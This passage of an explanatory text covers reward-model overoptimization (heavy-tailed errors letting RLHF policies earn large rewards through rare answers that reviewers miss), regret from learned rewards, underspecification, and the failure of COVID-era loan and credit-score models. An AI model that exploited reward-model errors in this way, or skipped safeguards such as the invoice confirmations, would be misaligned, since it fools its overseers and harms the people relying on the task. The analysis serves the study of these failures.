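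This penalty can fail if the error is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the chance of an error above t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t. The rewards are then heavy-tailed too. The proof constructs a model that behaves almost exactly like the base model, except that with a small probability c/t it gives an answer whose reward exceeds t. Those rare answers add about c or more to the average reward however large t is, because c/t × t = c. Their cost in KL divergence is roughly

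(c/t) × ln( (c/t) / P(U > t) )

where P(U > t) is the base model's chance of giving such an answer. With a heavy tail, the cost goes to zero as t rises. Here is an invented comparison with c = 10, in which the heavy-tailed reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³ and the light-tailed reward with probability e^(−t).

| Reward of the rare answers | How often the model gives them | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
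|---|---|---|---|
| Above 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| Above 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| Above 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

Every row raises the average reward by about 10 or more. With a heavy tail, a model can therefore reach any average reward with almost no penalty, whatever the value of β. If V is light-tailed, a model this close to the base model can't have a much higher V, so nearly all the extra reward is error. "Catastrophic" is a strong word for this, since the theorem shows only that the trained model ends up no better than the base model. But the problem would be hard to find by inspection, because in the last row, a reviewer who reads 1,000 answers has a 99% chance of seeing none of the rare ones.

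If the error X and the true value V are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, relaxing the KL penalty raises V without limit. The outcome also depends on the tails if a developer uses no KL penalty and keeps only the answers whose reward exceeds a rising threshold. When one component of the reward has a much heavier tail than the other, an extremely high reward nearly always comes from that component. If that component is the error, selecting for high reward doesn't increase V.

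Even with light-tailed errors, optimizing a proxy can fail to keep raising the true value, V, if the errors depend on V. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which V has a standard normal distribution. The error has a variance of 4 for answers with V between −1 and 1, and is zero for all others. It averages zero at every level of V, yet selecting for ever higher rewards never gets V above that middle range, because only answers within it can have errors that raise their reward. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a worse case, in which the errors are heavy-tailed and tend to be largest where the true value is smallest, so selecting hard enough on the proxy drives the true value to its minimum.

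Kwa and colleagues examined whether rewards are light-tailed or heavy-tailed in two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They used the models to score 30,000 strings of random tokens (word fragments), and used the larger one, Starling, to score 16,000 texts from a chatbot as well. The rewards mostly looked normally distributed, and therefore light-tailed, although Starling's scores for random strings were ambiguous. They also searched for strings with unusually high rewards. A chatbot that used the best of these 1% of the time would raise its average reward by less than 0.03, which is very little for a KL divergence of about 13.

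That result is reassuring about two small models, but no search can cover the more than 10^2000 possible strings. Kwa and colleagues also note that *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* found that true quality fell as optimization continued, which should not happen if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. They suspect that the errors depend on quality.

Capping the reward removes the heavy tail, which is a sensible remedy if the extreme scores are mistakes but can be a bad one if they are real. Financial returns, for example, are heavy-tailed, and a trading agent with capped rewards would receive the same penalty for every loss beyond the cap, however large.

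### Low test error and high regret

Developers can also test a reward model before training a policy (a rule for choosing actions) on it. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) proved that a sufficiently low average test error guarantees low *regret*, the gap in true reward between the best possible policy and the one that training produces. But they also proved that for any fixed test error, however small, some realistic data distributions allow high regret.

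Both statements are true in the invoice agent example. Suppose its reward model learns from the records of clerks who confirmed the supplier's bank details 9,999 times out of 10,000. Confirming is worth 1. Skipping is worth −50 on average, because payments are occasionally misdirected, but the reward model values it at 2. The average error on the records is 52/10,000, or 0.0052, which looks excellent. An agent that maximizes the learned reward will skip every confirmation, with a regret of 51 per invoice.

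An average error below 0.0051 would have ruled this out. If the clerks had skipped only once in a million invoices, the error would have to be below 0.000051. The safe level depends on how rare the worst action is in the data, and the optimizer may take that rare action routinely. Fluri and colleagues show that similar problems persist when training penalizes departures from the original policy, as in RLHF.

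### Models that tie on the test

Ordinary prediction has a similar problem, even when the test labels are correct. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process *underspecified* if it could produce many models that do equally well on held-out data (cases not used in training). Those models can behave very differently in new conditions.

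One example is a simple epidemic model with two unknowns, the daily transmission rate r and the number of days D a person stays infectious. Early in an outbreak, cases grow at a rate of r − 1/D, so early data can only determine that difference. A transmission rate of 0.3 with ten infectious days fits the data exactly as well as a rate of 0.7 with two, because both give growth of 0.2 a day. But at the peak, 30% of the population would be infected with the ten-day illness, compared with only 4.5% for the two-day illness.

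D'Amour and colleagues also trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seed, the number that sets the arbitrary choices at the start of training. On the standard test they averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, the standard deviation was 2.4 points, and a classifier's accuracy on the standard test was a poor predictor of its accuracy here. Average accuracy also fell to 19.7%. Underspecification explains the differences between classifiers but not this drop, most of which was common to all 50. On photographs of objects in unusual settings, the standard deviation was only 0.2 points.

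The pattern also appeared in medical data. The team built 1,000 formulas that predict eye pressure from genes, all about equally accurate for British people. Their ranking on the British test had a correlation of only 0.135 with their ranking on people from other backgrounds. Ten models that detect eye disease varied more in accuracy on images from a camera type missing from their training data than on the standard test.

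When a task is underspecified, several models can tie on test accuracy, and one of them may also handle the new conditions well. Choosing that model would improve safety without lowering test accuracy, but the owner needs some other test to find it.

### The best models at a new hospital

A test in one new setting can also mislead if the owner looks only at its average result. In the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) article *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, Jarvis reported that some of the best models at one hospital were the worst on up to 75% of patients at another. The underlying study, *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), supports a somewhat weaker claim.

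The researchers trained 1,800 models on four collections of chest X-rays to predict whether an image showed any abnormality, then tested them on 71,433 images from a fifth collection. Models that did better on the original four usually did better on the fifth, with a correlation of 0.86. The researchers then searched the fifth collection for images on which this relation reversed. They found a set of 55,000, about 77% of the total, with a correlation of −0.60.

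The 75% figure is the approximate size of a set of images that the researchers searched for. On that set, models that did better in the original conditions tended to do worse, though the top model didn't necessarily come last. The search alone doesn't explain this result, because the researchers ran it with some models and measured the correlation on others. Randomly chosen images kept the positive correlation, and the images that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero.

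A relation can reverse on three-quarters of the images and still hold overall. Suppose model A is 2 points less accurate than model B on 77% of the images and 12 points more accurate on the other 23%. Its overall accuracy is then about 1.2 points higher, since −0.77 × 2 + 0.23 × 12 ≈ 1.2. This is the weak-subgroup problem, except that nobody had labelled the subgroup. The reversal made some medical sense, because models with better overall results did worse on patients with certain conditions of the lining of the lungs. But one category of those conditions appeared in 68% of the selected images and 61% of all the new images, a difference that a hospital could easily overlook.

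The size of the effect varied widely. On a set of drawings and photographs, the search found a reversal in only 6% of the new images. When used without further training, models trained on both pictures and text showed no reversal on any dataset the team tested. Salaudeen and colleagues do not count this as evidence of robustness, since the images may have been in those models' training data.

### Designs tuned to expected disturbances

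In these examples, fragility is a by-product that nobody wanted or noticed, but a model from the late 1990s shows that it can also come directly from good design. Carlson and Doyle's *Highly Optimized Tolerance* models a forest on a square grid, where a spark burns every tree connected to the spot where it lands. The designer knows where sparks are likely and leaves gaps between trees as firebreaks, to maximize the average number of trees left after a spark. The best designs put many firebreaks where sparks are common and few where they are rare. On average, they keep over 90% of the grid covered in unburnt trees, far more than a random layout can.

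In a smaller version, a forest has a dry zone and a wet zone of 100 hectares each, and enough firebreaks to divide it into 12 plots. Plots within the same zone are equal in size. A fire burns one whole plot, and 99% of sparks land in the dry zone.

| Plots in dry zone / wet zone | Average loss, expected sparks | Average loss, sparks split evenly | Largest fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 / 6 | 16.7 ha | 16.7 ha | 16.7 ha |
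| 11 / 1 | 10.0 ha | 54.5 ha | 100 ha |
| 10 / 2 | 10.4 ha | 30.0 ha | 50 ha |

The layout with 11 dry plots and one wet plot has the lowest average loss under the expected distribution of sparks. It loses 6.7 fewer hectares per fire than the even layout, but 37.8 more if a change of climate spreads the sparks evenly. A long record of small fires would only confirm that the designer had placed the firebreaks well for the expected distribution.

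In Carlson and Doyle's grid, tuning produces a heavy-tailed distribution of fire sizes even when the spark distribution has thin tails. The tuned forest is also sensitive to small flaws, because a single tree growing in a firebreak lets the fire through. A forest planted at random lacks this weakness but does much worse on average. Carlson and Doyle say the model is at best remotely connected with real forest management. They argue by analogy, not measurement, that power grids and computer networks show the same combination of robustness and fragility.

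### Changing the objective

If optimizing the average causes the problem, a designer could optimize something else, such as the average squared loss, which leads to the 10/2 layout in the small forest. Moving one plot from the dry zone to the wet zone halves the largest fire and raises the average loss by only 0.4 hectares. *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion* finds a similar effect in Carlson and Doyle's model, where a risk-averse designer has far fewer disastrous fires.

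Machine learning has two standard versions of this idea. One is to train on CVaR, the mean loss in the worst cases, in place of the overall mean. For a model h with random loss L(h), Holland (2024), in *Criterion Collapse and Loss Distribution Control*, gives the objective in a form that suits training:

minimize over h and θ:  θ + 1/(1 − α) × E[ max(0, L(h) − θ) ]

The best θ is the value at risk, so only losses above that value change the model. With α at 90%, training concentrates on the hardest 10% of cases.

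The other is *distributionally robust optimization* (DRO), which prepares for the worst distribution within a chosen distance of the data:

minimize over w:  max { R(w, q) : Δ(q, q₀) ≤ ρ }

Here w is the model's adjustable settings, R(w, q) is its average loss under distribution q, q₀ is the distribution of the data, Δ measures the distance between distributions, and ρ is the largest shift the designer wants to cover.

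Neither objective helps if each case is scored only as right or wrong. Holland recounts proofs that, with such scores, the model with the lowest error rate is also optimal for CVaR and for a broad class of DRO objectives. For example, the worst 5% of cases for a model with a 2% error rate contain all its errors, so its CVaR is 2/5, or 0.4. A model with a 3% error rate has a CVaR of 0.6, so CVaR ranks the two models in the same order as their error rates. CVaR would therefore help with the invoice agent only if the score included how much money went astray, not just whether each invoice was settled correctly.

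Caution usually has a downside. *Beyond Expectation* (2026) trains agents to cross a grid beside a cliff, and the risk-averse agent stays farthest from the edge while the risk-seeking one walks along it. *Learning Distributionally Robust First-Order Methods for Convex Optimization* (2026) notes that algorithms designed for the worst case can do poorly on typical problems, and uses DRO as a compromise. CVaR training can also be wasteful. A simple version that learns from the worst 5% of outputs discards the other 95%, as *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) points out.

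Recent tests suggest that reducing tail risk doesn't always worsen the average. *BCPPO* (2026) compares a tail-aware method for training agents with its rivals in 30 pairings. The method had both higher reward and lower CVaR of cost in 13 pairings, and did better on one measure but worse on the other in the remaining 17. With only five training runs per average, its advantage on both measures was statistically clear in just three pairings. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) reports the most favourable result. It trained models of human preferences on tail risk, and they improved on the worst quarter of cases in all four test groups, including groups that the training had not targeted.

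### Shifts the designer left out

CVaR training protects against a change in how common the known cases are. At the 95% level, it is equivalent to minimizing the average loss under the worst reweighting of the data that multiplies no case's weight by more than 20. Slumps that make up 1% of the lender's record can therefore be weighted as if they made up 20%, but if the record contains no slumps, their weight stays at 0%. DRO with KL divergence has the same limitation, because the divergence is infinite for any distribution that includes cases missing from the data. Some other distances allow new cases, but the designer must still decide which new cases count as close.

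Asking a model for more caution still leaves its behaviour in new conditions unchecked. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) trains one language model that takes the desired level of caution as an input, and the model stays competitive at levels not used in training. However, a new level changes how much weight the hard cases get without adding new kinds of cases.

Choosing ρ is also difficult. Cetinkaya, Agirman and Tekin (2026), in *Robust Satisficing Ensemble*, point out that a small set of allowed shifts may miss the one that happens, while a large set can make the model too cautious. They avoid choosing ρ by setting an acceptable loss τ on the original data and then minimizing the model's *fragility*, the smallest κ for which

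R(w, q) ≤ τ + κ × Δ(q, q₀) for every q

Fragility limits how fast the loss can grow as conditions move away from the data. That limit depends on the choice of Δ, which here measures changes in how common each class of case is and assumes that the cases within a class stay the same. An oil slump would break that assumption, because borrowers who look identical on paper would start to default. The method still beat several rivals on two datasets with natural shifts, so its protection can extend somewhat beyond the changes the mathematics covers.

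Salaudeen and colleagues cite several studies in which no method designed for new conditions consistently beat ordinary training for average performance on two leading collections of tests. A lender who anticipates an oil slump can simulate one and train a lending rule to handle it. The rule may still favour workers who all commute over the same bridge, and the simulation will not reveal this unless someone thinks to include a bridge closure.

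## Why did bank loss forecasts fail during COVID-19?

Banks predict loan losses partly from unemployment, because people who lose their jobs usually lose the income they need to repay their loans. In the spring of 2020 US unemployment more than tripled, but government relief supported household incomes and the predicted defaults did not happen. The episode shows that a relationship lenders had long relied on can break, but because the models overestimated losses, it isn't an example of a hidden loss that later materialized.

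### From unemployment to expected defaults

A credit model estimates a borrower's *probability of default*, the chance that the borrower stops paying within a set period. Fritsch and Prescott (2026), in *Macroeconomic Parameter Instability in Auto Loan Loss Models*, built one for US car loans. Every six months, each loan is in one of four states. It is current, delinquent (30 to 89 days late), in default (at least 90 days late, repossessed, bankrupt or written off), or closed for another reason, such as early repayment. The model estimates the chance of moving from one state to another. For a current loan,

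P(default) / P(stays current) = exp(xβ) × exp(zγ)

where x describes the borrower and the loan, z describes the economy, and β and γ are weights fitted to past loans. The ratio on the left is the *relative risk* of default.

Because the terms multiply, a given change in one scales the relative risk by a fixed factor. In data from 2000 to 2019, borrowers with a credit score below 560 had about 22 times the relative risk of those above 760. Each extra percentage point in the yearly rise of a state's unemployment rate increased the relative risk by 9%. This effect is small compared with that of credit scores, but unemployment can rise by many points at once and affects every borrower in the state.

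To look further ahead, the lender chains the steps together. Suppose that in each half-year a current loan has an 84% chance of staying current, a 3% chance of becoming delinquent and a 1% chance of default, while a delinquent loan has a 30% chance of default. The chance that a current loan defaults within a year is then

1% + 84% × 1% + 3% × 30% ≈ 2.7%

A real forecast also needs a projection of unemployment, so it can fail because the projection is wrong or because the model's weights no longer fit.

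### What CECL requires

Banks subtract an *allowance* from the value of their loans to cover the amount they don't expect to collect. Under the old US accounting rule, they could count only losses that were already probable, so they were slow to raise their allowances in the 2007–09 crisis. *New Accounting Framework Faces Its First Test* (Loudis, Pechenik and colleagues, 2021) shows that allowances peaked around 2010, after the recession had ended. The Financial Accounting Standards Board, which sets US accounting standards, responded to this delay with a rule called *current expected credit losses* (CECL). Most large and mid-sized banks adopted it on January 1, 2020.

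CECL makes a bank set aside money for losses over the whole life of a loan as soon as it makes the loan. According to the Federal Reserve's *Interagency Policy Statement on Allowances for Credit Losses*, the bank must consider past events, current conditions and "reasonable and supportable" forecasts. For years those forecasts don't cover, it uses historical loss rates. The rule doesn't prescribe a model, and it lets managers adjust the result for anything the model leaves out.

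Suppose a bank has $10 million of car loans and expects 5% of them to default, losing 40% of the balance on those that do. Its allowance is $200,000. If a worse unemployment forecast raises expected defaults to 8%, the allowance becomes $320,000, and the extra $120,000 comes out of this quarter's profit, even if every borrower is still paying on time. CECL therefore gets banks to prepare for losses earlier, but it also makes their accounts depend much more on forecasts and models.

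### Higher unemployment and lower losses

The new rule, CECL, had been in effect for less than three months when the pandemic reached the US economy. Unemployment jumped from 4.4% in March 2020 to 14.7% in April. Loudis and colleagues tracked the allowances of banks that had adopted CECL and of those still on the old rule, measuring changes from the end of 2019.

| Change in allowances | CECL banks | Other banks |
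|---|---|---|
| On adopting CECL | +37% | n/a |
| First half of 2020 | +76% | +32% |
| June 2020 to June 2021 | −49% | −1% |

By June 2020 the CECL banks had more than doubled their allowances. But the Federal Reserve data behind these figures show that net charge-offs (loans written off, minus later recoveries) were about 0.1% of all loans in each quarter of 2020. In late 2009, with unemployment at 10%, the quarterly figure was 0.9%.

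Cristian deRitis, an economist at Moody's Analytics, explained why the forecasts failed in *COVID-19 Broke My Credit Loss Model* (2020). Unemployment had been a good proxy for default risk because borrowers who lose their jobs usually lose the income they need to repay their loans. In 2020, stimulus cheques and unemployment benefits replaced that income, and many households ended up with more money than before. Lenders also offered forbearance, which let borrowers pause or reduce payments without being recorded as late.

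Low charge-offs don't prove that the banks had little exposure to a slump. Feldman and Schmidt (2021), in *Government fiscal support protected banks from huge losses during the COVID-19 crisis*, estimate that relief to borrowers gave banks as much as $300 billion in indirect support. Without that relief, the banks might have suffered much of the loss that the models predicted.

The extra caution had a drawback, because a larger allowance reduces a bank's capital and might discourage lending. Loudis and colleagues found little evidence that it discouraged lending, but regulators had allowed banks to delay most of the effect on their capital requirements.

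### Bad economic forecasts and broken relations

A sound forecast can look too cautious when the bad outcome it allowed for doesn't occur, as in the peso problem, so an unused allowance doesn't prove that the model was bad. Canals-Cerdá therefore examined errors in the economic forecasts separately from errors in the models that use those forecasts to predict defaults.

In 2020, the average one-year-ahead unemployment forecast in the Philadelphia Fed's survey of professional forecasters missed by 9 percentage points. Its largest miss before the pandemic was 4 points, during the Great Recession of 2007–09. But the forecasts made in 2019 were too low, which on its own would have led banks to set aside too little for loan losses. Forecasts made during the slump may have been too gloomy, but forecast errors were not the only problem.

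To separate errors in the models from errors in the unemployment forecasts, Canals-Cerdá gave the models the unemployment rates that actually occurred. He fitted a model to car loans that banks and credit unions made from 2001 to 2017, and used it to predict defaults in the first nine quarters of each *vintage*, the group of loans made in the same period. The predictions were reasonable up to the 2018 vintage. For vintages whose nine quarters ran into the pandemic, the model predicted a dramatic rise in defaults that never happened, an error that a perfect unemployment forecast would not have prevented.

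Canals-Cerdá describes the problem as a missing variable. If s stands for the characteristics of the loans, m for economic conditions and g for government help, defaults follow

y = Φ(s, m, g) + ε

where ε is random scatter. Models fitted before 2020 contained only s and m, because the historical data included no help on this scale. They could not estimate its effect, and in 2020 it arrived at the same moment as the unemployment.

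A version fitted to the same 2001–17 loans without economic variables did much better in the pandemic. Omitting these variables doesn't always help, though. In a similar comparison Canals-Cerdá ran on credit cards, the model without unemployment was much better in the pandemic, but the model that included unemployment reacted faster to the Great Recession.

The direction of the error also depends on what the data lack. Canals-Cerdá's model fitted to 2001–05 vintages drew on years of mostly low unemployment. It did poorly in the Great Recession, when defaults were much higher. *Forecasting credit card portfolio losses in the Great Recession*, by Canals-Cerdá and Kerr, found that card models fitted to years without a serious downturn severely underpredicted losses for some groups of borrowers. The 2020 models instead overpredicted losses, because their data lacked a large rescue. A lender who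 knew only that the data omitted something important could not have known whether the forecast would be too high or too low.

### Overlays

Developing and checking a new model takes months, and banks had to publish accounts every quarter. They relied heavily on *overlays*, which are judgment-based adjustments to a model's output. DeRitis described three stopgaps that modellers could use in the summer of 2020:

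- run the model as usual, then override the result with a more plausible figure
- feed it an "effective unemployment rate" that allows for benefit payments
- trust the estimates for the first and third quarters and draw a line between them to replace the second

He thought auditors would probably object more to altered inputs than to an open adjustment at the end. All three depend on educated guesses, since nobody had seen such an event before.

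Canals-Cerdá reviewed the public reports of ten US banks with over $100 billion in assets and large consumer businesses. The banks saw that relief was reducing late payments, but they often declined to count its full benefit because it might only be delaying the losses. Some of the caution in their allowances therefore came from managers, so readers can't tell from the published totals how far off the models alone were.

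The problem reversed as the economy recovered. Risk.net reported in *From one extreme to another* that the same models were now forecasting losses that lenders considered too low, so banks raised the forecasts by hand, using adjustments known as overlays. The Basel Committee, the international body of bank supervisors, accepted in its *Newsletter on Covid-19 related credit risk issues* (2022) that these adjustments were generally appropriate but said that banks needed better controls over them. Its *Newsletter on credit risk issues* (2023) reported that banks were still using sizeable overlays. An overlay can correct a forecast when the person making it understands what has changed, but the forecast's accuracy then depends on that person's judgment.

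### The shrinking effect of unemployment

Fritsch and Prescott studied what happened to the models as new data came in. They used 296,388 car loans from the same sample of credit histories that Canals-Cerdá used, observed every six months from June 2000 to June 2025. They fitted their model to the years up to 2006 and predicted the next half-year. They then added the new data, refitted the model and predicted again, repeating this to the end of the sample.

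In 2006 an extra percentage point of unemployment raised the estimated relative risk of default by 16%. That figure is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11% to 21%, because the early data covered only one mild recession. The estimate fell to just under 10% after the 2007–09 crisis, then to about 3% after 2020, and has stayed there. For loans from banks and credit unions taken separately, the estimate became statistically indistinguishable from zero.

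They also tested how inaccurate a lender's forecasts would have been with the old weights. Using the model as it stood in December 2019 and the actual path of unemployment and house prices, they forecast defaults over 2020 and 2021. The forecast default rate was about 1 percentage point too high, an overstatement of 25%. By comparison, the model's two-year forecasts from 2007 to 2025 were off by about 10% on average. A simpler type of model that many banks and regulators use overstated defaults by 34%. The errors were largest in absolute terms for the riskiest borrowers, but largest relative to actual defaults for the safest.

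Refitting the model with data up to June 2020 removed about two-thirds of the error. When Fritsch and Prescott restored the old unemployment weight in the refitted model, about half of that improvement disappeared. The change in the unemployment weight therefore accounts for roughly a third of the original error, and changes in other weights account for another third. The rest remained after refitting.

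To test whether forbearance could explain all this, Fritsch and Prescott repeated the exercise without the loans that had entered forbearance, and the forecasts were almost identical. When they added a variable marking 2020 and 2021 as special, the unemployment effect still fell, but more slowly, and it settled slightly higher.

The marker in the second check lets the general level of defaults differ in those two years, but the check still assumes that an extra percentage point of unemployment has the same effect in every year. States with huge job losses and few defaults in 2020 would therefore still pull down the estimate of that effect. Neither check removes the effect of stimulus cheques, which went to borrowers whether or not they used forbearance.

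Each refit uses all the data since 2000, so every later estimate includes the enormous swings in unemployment in 2020, which probably have a large influence on it. Although the estimate stays at 3% until 2025, unemployment may therefore have had a larger effect than that in 2023 or 2024.

The decline that began in 2007–09 is harder to attribute to pandemic relief. Defaults rose in that crisis, but by less than the model predicted. One possible reason is that the formula compounds the effect of each point of unemployment. At 16% a point, a ten-point rise multiplies relative risk by 4.4, and data from mild years can't show whether the real effect compounds this way. If it levels off, the estimate would fall after any severe recession, even if the underlying relation didn't change. This would be the first version of extremal Goodhart, in which a simplification fits only the observed range.

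### What a refitted model would predict

Whatever the cause, forecasts now depend heavily on which data are used. The table shows the forecast from each successive estimate for a recession in which unemployment rises by six points.

| Data used to fit the model | Effect of one extra point | Relative default risk after six extra points |
|---|---|---|
| 2000–2006 | +16% | 1.16⁶ ≈ 2.4 times |
| 2000–2019 | +9% | 1.09⁶ ≈ 1.7 times |
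| 2000 to after 2020 | +3% | 1.03⁶ ≈ 1.2 times |

If 1% of current loans normally default in half a year, about 2.4% would default in the recession according to the oldest estimate, and 1.2% according to the newest.

A model refitted on data from the 2020 relief period could understate losses in an ordinary recession, though this is an inference and not something Fritsch and Prescott observed. Suppose each extra point of unemployment adds half a point to the default rate, and relief in 2020 took that half point off again. Data from that year would show no relation between unemployment and default. A model with no variable for relief would estimate that unemployment has no effect on defaults, so it would predict few extra defaults in a recession without relief. The normal practice of updating a model with recent data would then have replaced the cautious overestimate of 2020 with a dangerous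 underestimate.

The credit card model in the Federal Reserve's 2025 stress test used no data from 2020 or later. In October 2025, the Federal Reserve's *Proposed Model Changes for 2026 Stress Test* (2025) proposed including data up to June 2023, with a marker for the pandemic. Unlike Fritsch and Prescott's marker, this one gives unemployment a separate effect during the rescue period, so the estimated effect for other years can stay high. Without the marker, the Federal Reserve warns, the model would "lose significant sensitivity" to unemployment. Some banks have simply excluded pandemic data, according to the Basel Committee's 2022 newsletter, while others keep the data and correct the results with overlays.

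Evidence from the years since the rescue doesn't show whether the link between unemployment and loan losses has really weakened. Credit card delinquencies rose by slightly more than 1.2 percentage points between early 2023 and late 2024. In a Federal Reserve (2025) model, most of the rise comes from easier credit for riskier borrowers and higher real debt, with a smaller role for unemployment. But there was no recession in that period, so this is weak evidence of how a jump in unemployment would affect delinquencies. Those borrowers' credit scores had also risen during the relief, which complicates the comparison.

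### Repairs found after the event

Better models were possible, at least in hindsight. Sengupta and Wheeler (2024), in *Credit card loss forecasting*, took monthly account data from the largest US card banks for 2008 to 2018 and built models like those the banks had been using. They then applied the models to 2019–21 and looked for changes that would have reduced the errors. Two simple ones made a significant difference:

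- adding measures of the economy beyond the labour market, which had supplied the main economic variables in many older models
- adjusting the economic variables so that they respond to sustained changes and not to brief swings

The second change matters because the spike in unemployment was short. The rate was about 4%, 13%, 9% and 7% in the four quarters of 2020. A model based on the worst quarter would use 13%, while one based on the average for the year would use about 8%.

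Sengupta and Wheeler found that their changes did not significantly worsen the fit to earlier years, including the Great Recession, even though a model that smooths its inputs might react too slowly to a long recession. This makes the result more convincing than a fix that works only for the pandemic. However, they chose the changes after seeing the errors, and the pandemic is a single episode. They believe the changes would make models more robust to future downturns, but this can only be tested in another unfamiliar recession.

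Several other fixes would have helped in 2020. A lender could have dropped unemployment from the model, as Canals-Cerdá did, or used household income, which deRitis considered the most obvious solution even though income data are patchy and late. In a long recession without relief, the model based on income would predict more defaults as soon as pay fell, while the one without unemployment would do so only after borrowers began to fall behind. Before 2020 a lender had little basis for choosing between income and unemployment, because the two had usually moved together.

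## Did credit scores still measure risk after pandemic relief?

Pandemic relief disrupted banks' loss forecasts and also changed the scores that lenders use to judge individual borrowers. A *credit score* is a number, from 300 to 850 on the widely used FICO scale, that ranks people by how likely they are to fall behind on their debts. After 2020, the scores still put borrowers in roughly the right order, but a given score meant a higher risk than before. There is good evidence for this change, but its contribution to lenders' later losses is disputed because car prices, interest rates and lenders' willingness to take risks also changed in those years.

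### How scores rose while people skipped payments

Credit scores depend mainly on payment history, the amount owed and *utilization*, the share of a borrower's credit limits in use (Goodman, Li and colleagues, 2021, *Developments in the Credit Score Distribution over 2020*). Ordinarily, a lender can report a paused loan as past due, which lowers the borrower's score. The CARES Act, the US relief law of March 2020, let homeowners with federally backed mortgages pause payments for up to a year, automatically paused most student loans, and temporarily required lenders to report paused loans as "current".

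Payment history was therefore a much weaker sign of whether these borrowers could pay. About 8% of them were already behind on their mortgages when they entered forbearance, and lenders then reported the vast majority as current, according to Insurance Journal's *Fed Warns Credit Scores 'May Lose Some Power' After Covid* (2021). Others used forbearance as a precaution, and *Government and Private Household Debt Relief* (2021) found that a fifth of borrowers in forbearance kept paying in full. A credit report could list a borrower as current whether they paid every month or not at all.

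*What's Next for Forborne Borrowers?* (New York Fed, Liberty Street Economics, 2021) reports that in the year from March 2020, the average credit score rose by 14 points among mortgage borrowers who had used forbearance and by 7 points among those who had not. Mortgage borrowers who started below 620 gained 57 points on average. The 7-point difference between the first two groups only roughly indicates forbearance's effect, because people with low scores used it more often and had more to gain from a year without a recorded missed payment.

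Some of the improvement in credit scores was real. Many people used relief money to pay down their credit cards, and Liberty Street Economics' *What Happens during Mortgage Forbearance?* (2021) found that borrowers in forbearance tended to repay other debts faster. But Goodman and colleagues concluded that forbearance was the main reason so many borrowers left the lowest score band in 2020, and that the change might not reflect better credit quality.

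A hypothetical lender accepts anyone who scores at least 660. Before the pandemic, 5% of borrowers scoring 660 to 679 defaulted, compared with 7% of those scoring 640 to 659. Then every score rises by 20 points, though nobody's finances change. The score still ranks borrowers as well as before, but the people in the 660 to 679 band are now those who used to score 640 to 659, and 7% of them default. The score has lost its *calibration*, the match between a score and the default rate it represents. If the lender keeps its cut-off at 660, it unintentionally loosens its standards by accepting borrowers it would previously have rejected.

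### The same loans in different bands

Lenders and regulators often sort borrowers into *subprime* (a score below 620), *near prime* (620 to 719) and *prime* (720 and above). *The Effects of Credit Score Migration* (Driscoll, Flagg and colleagues, 2024) reports that the subprime share of people with scores fell from about 23% to 18% during the pandemic. Meanwhile, subprime borrowers seemed to be in growing trouble, as the share of their car debt that was at least 30 days late rose from 12% in late 2019 to 15% in the third quarter of 2023, the highest since 2000.

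To see how much of this came from people changing bands, Driscoll and colleagues put every borrower back in their score band from the end of 2019. The table shows car loans in the third quarter of 2023, sorted both ways.

| Band | Share of car debt, actual scores | Late, actual scores | Share of car debt, 2019 scores | Late, 2019 scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subprime | 16.9% | 15.2% | 24.0% | 10.4% |
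| Near prime | 28.5% | 2.6% | 31.6% | 2.5% |
| Prime | 54.6% | 0.3% | 44.4% | 0.4% |
| All | 100% | 3.5% | 100% | 3.5% |

The overall rate must be the same either way because the loans are the same. For every $100 of car debt, late subprime debt is $2.57 with actual scores and $2.50 with 2019 scores. These amounts are close, but the subprime band contains $7 less debt with actual scores, so its rate is much higher. Credit cards show a similar pattern. Their subprime rate is 15.4% with actual scores and 9.5% with 2019 scores, and the overall rate is again 3.5% in both cases.

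Splitting an average by group can mislead over time if the groups' membership changes. Here, the subprime rate alone would have made borrowers' decline look larger than it was, and the 3.5% figure alone would not have shown that the bands had changed.

The gap between 15.2% and 10.4% probably overstates the effect of pandemic relief. By late 2023 the 2019 scores were almost four years old, so a borrower who was prime in 2019 and lost a job in 2022 still counts as prime in the recalculation. Old scores would miss such declines in any four-year period. Driscoll and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and say that 10.4% is not the "true" subprime rate. Relabelling also doesn't explain the whole problem, because overdue subprime car debt grew from about $30 billion to $40 billion between 2019 and 2023.

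### Label delay

A lender could recalibrate by checking how often people with each score now default, but it has to wait to see who defaults. In machine learning, the outcome a model learns to predict is called a *label*, and the wait for it is called *label delay*. A common label in lending is whether a borrower falls 90 days behind within 12 months of getting the loan. *PDx* (Amed, Chan and Banerjee, 2025) points out that with this label, the newest loans a model can learn from are already a year old when it goes into use. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) puts the usual delay in credit scoring at 12 to 36 months, compared with 30 to 180 days in fraud detection.

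Suppose a lender trained a model at the end of 2021. The newest loans with a full year of results would have dated from the end of 2020, and relief had supported those borrowers for much of that year. The model would have learned from credit scores that relief had raised and default rates that it had lowered. The lender would not have a full year of results for loans made in January 2022 until January 2023, after another year of lending.

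Lenders can monitor changes in applicants' scores without waiting for defaults. In 2021, such monitoring would have shown that scores had risen, but not whether applicants had become safer.

Waiting for complete outcomes can make calibration much worse. *Drift or Immaturity?* (2026) compares ways of predicting defaults over seven years. Models trained only on loans old enough to have a full seven-year record predicted 16% to 23% of the actual number of defaults in the 2006–12 tests, and 1.6 to 2.1 times the actual number in the 2013–18 tests. Their ranking was less affected, especially in the later period. They had about a 77% chance of rating a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter, compared with 79% to 83% for models trained with hindsight. A method that also learned from younger loans, and allowed for defaults still to come, predicted 64% of the actual number of defaults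 in the first period and 113% in the second.

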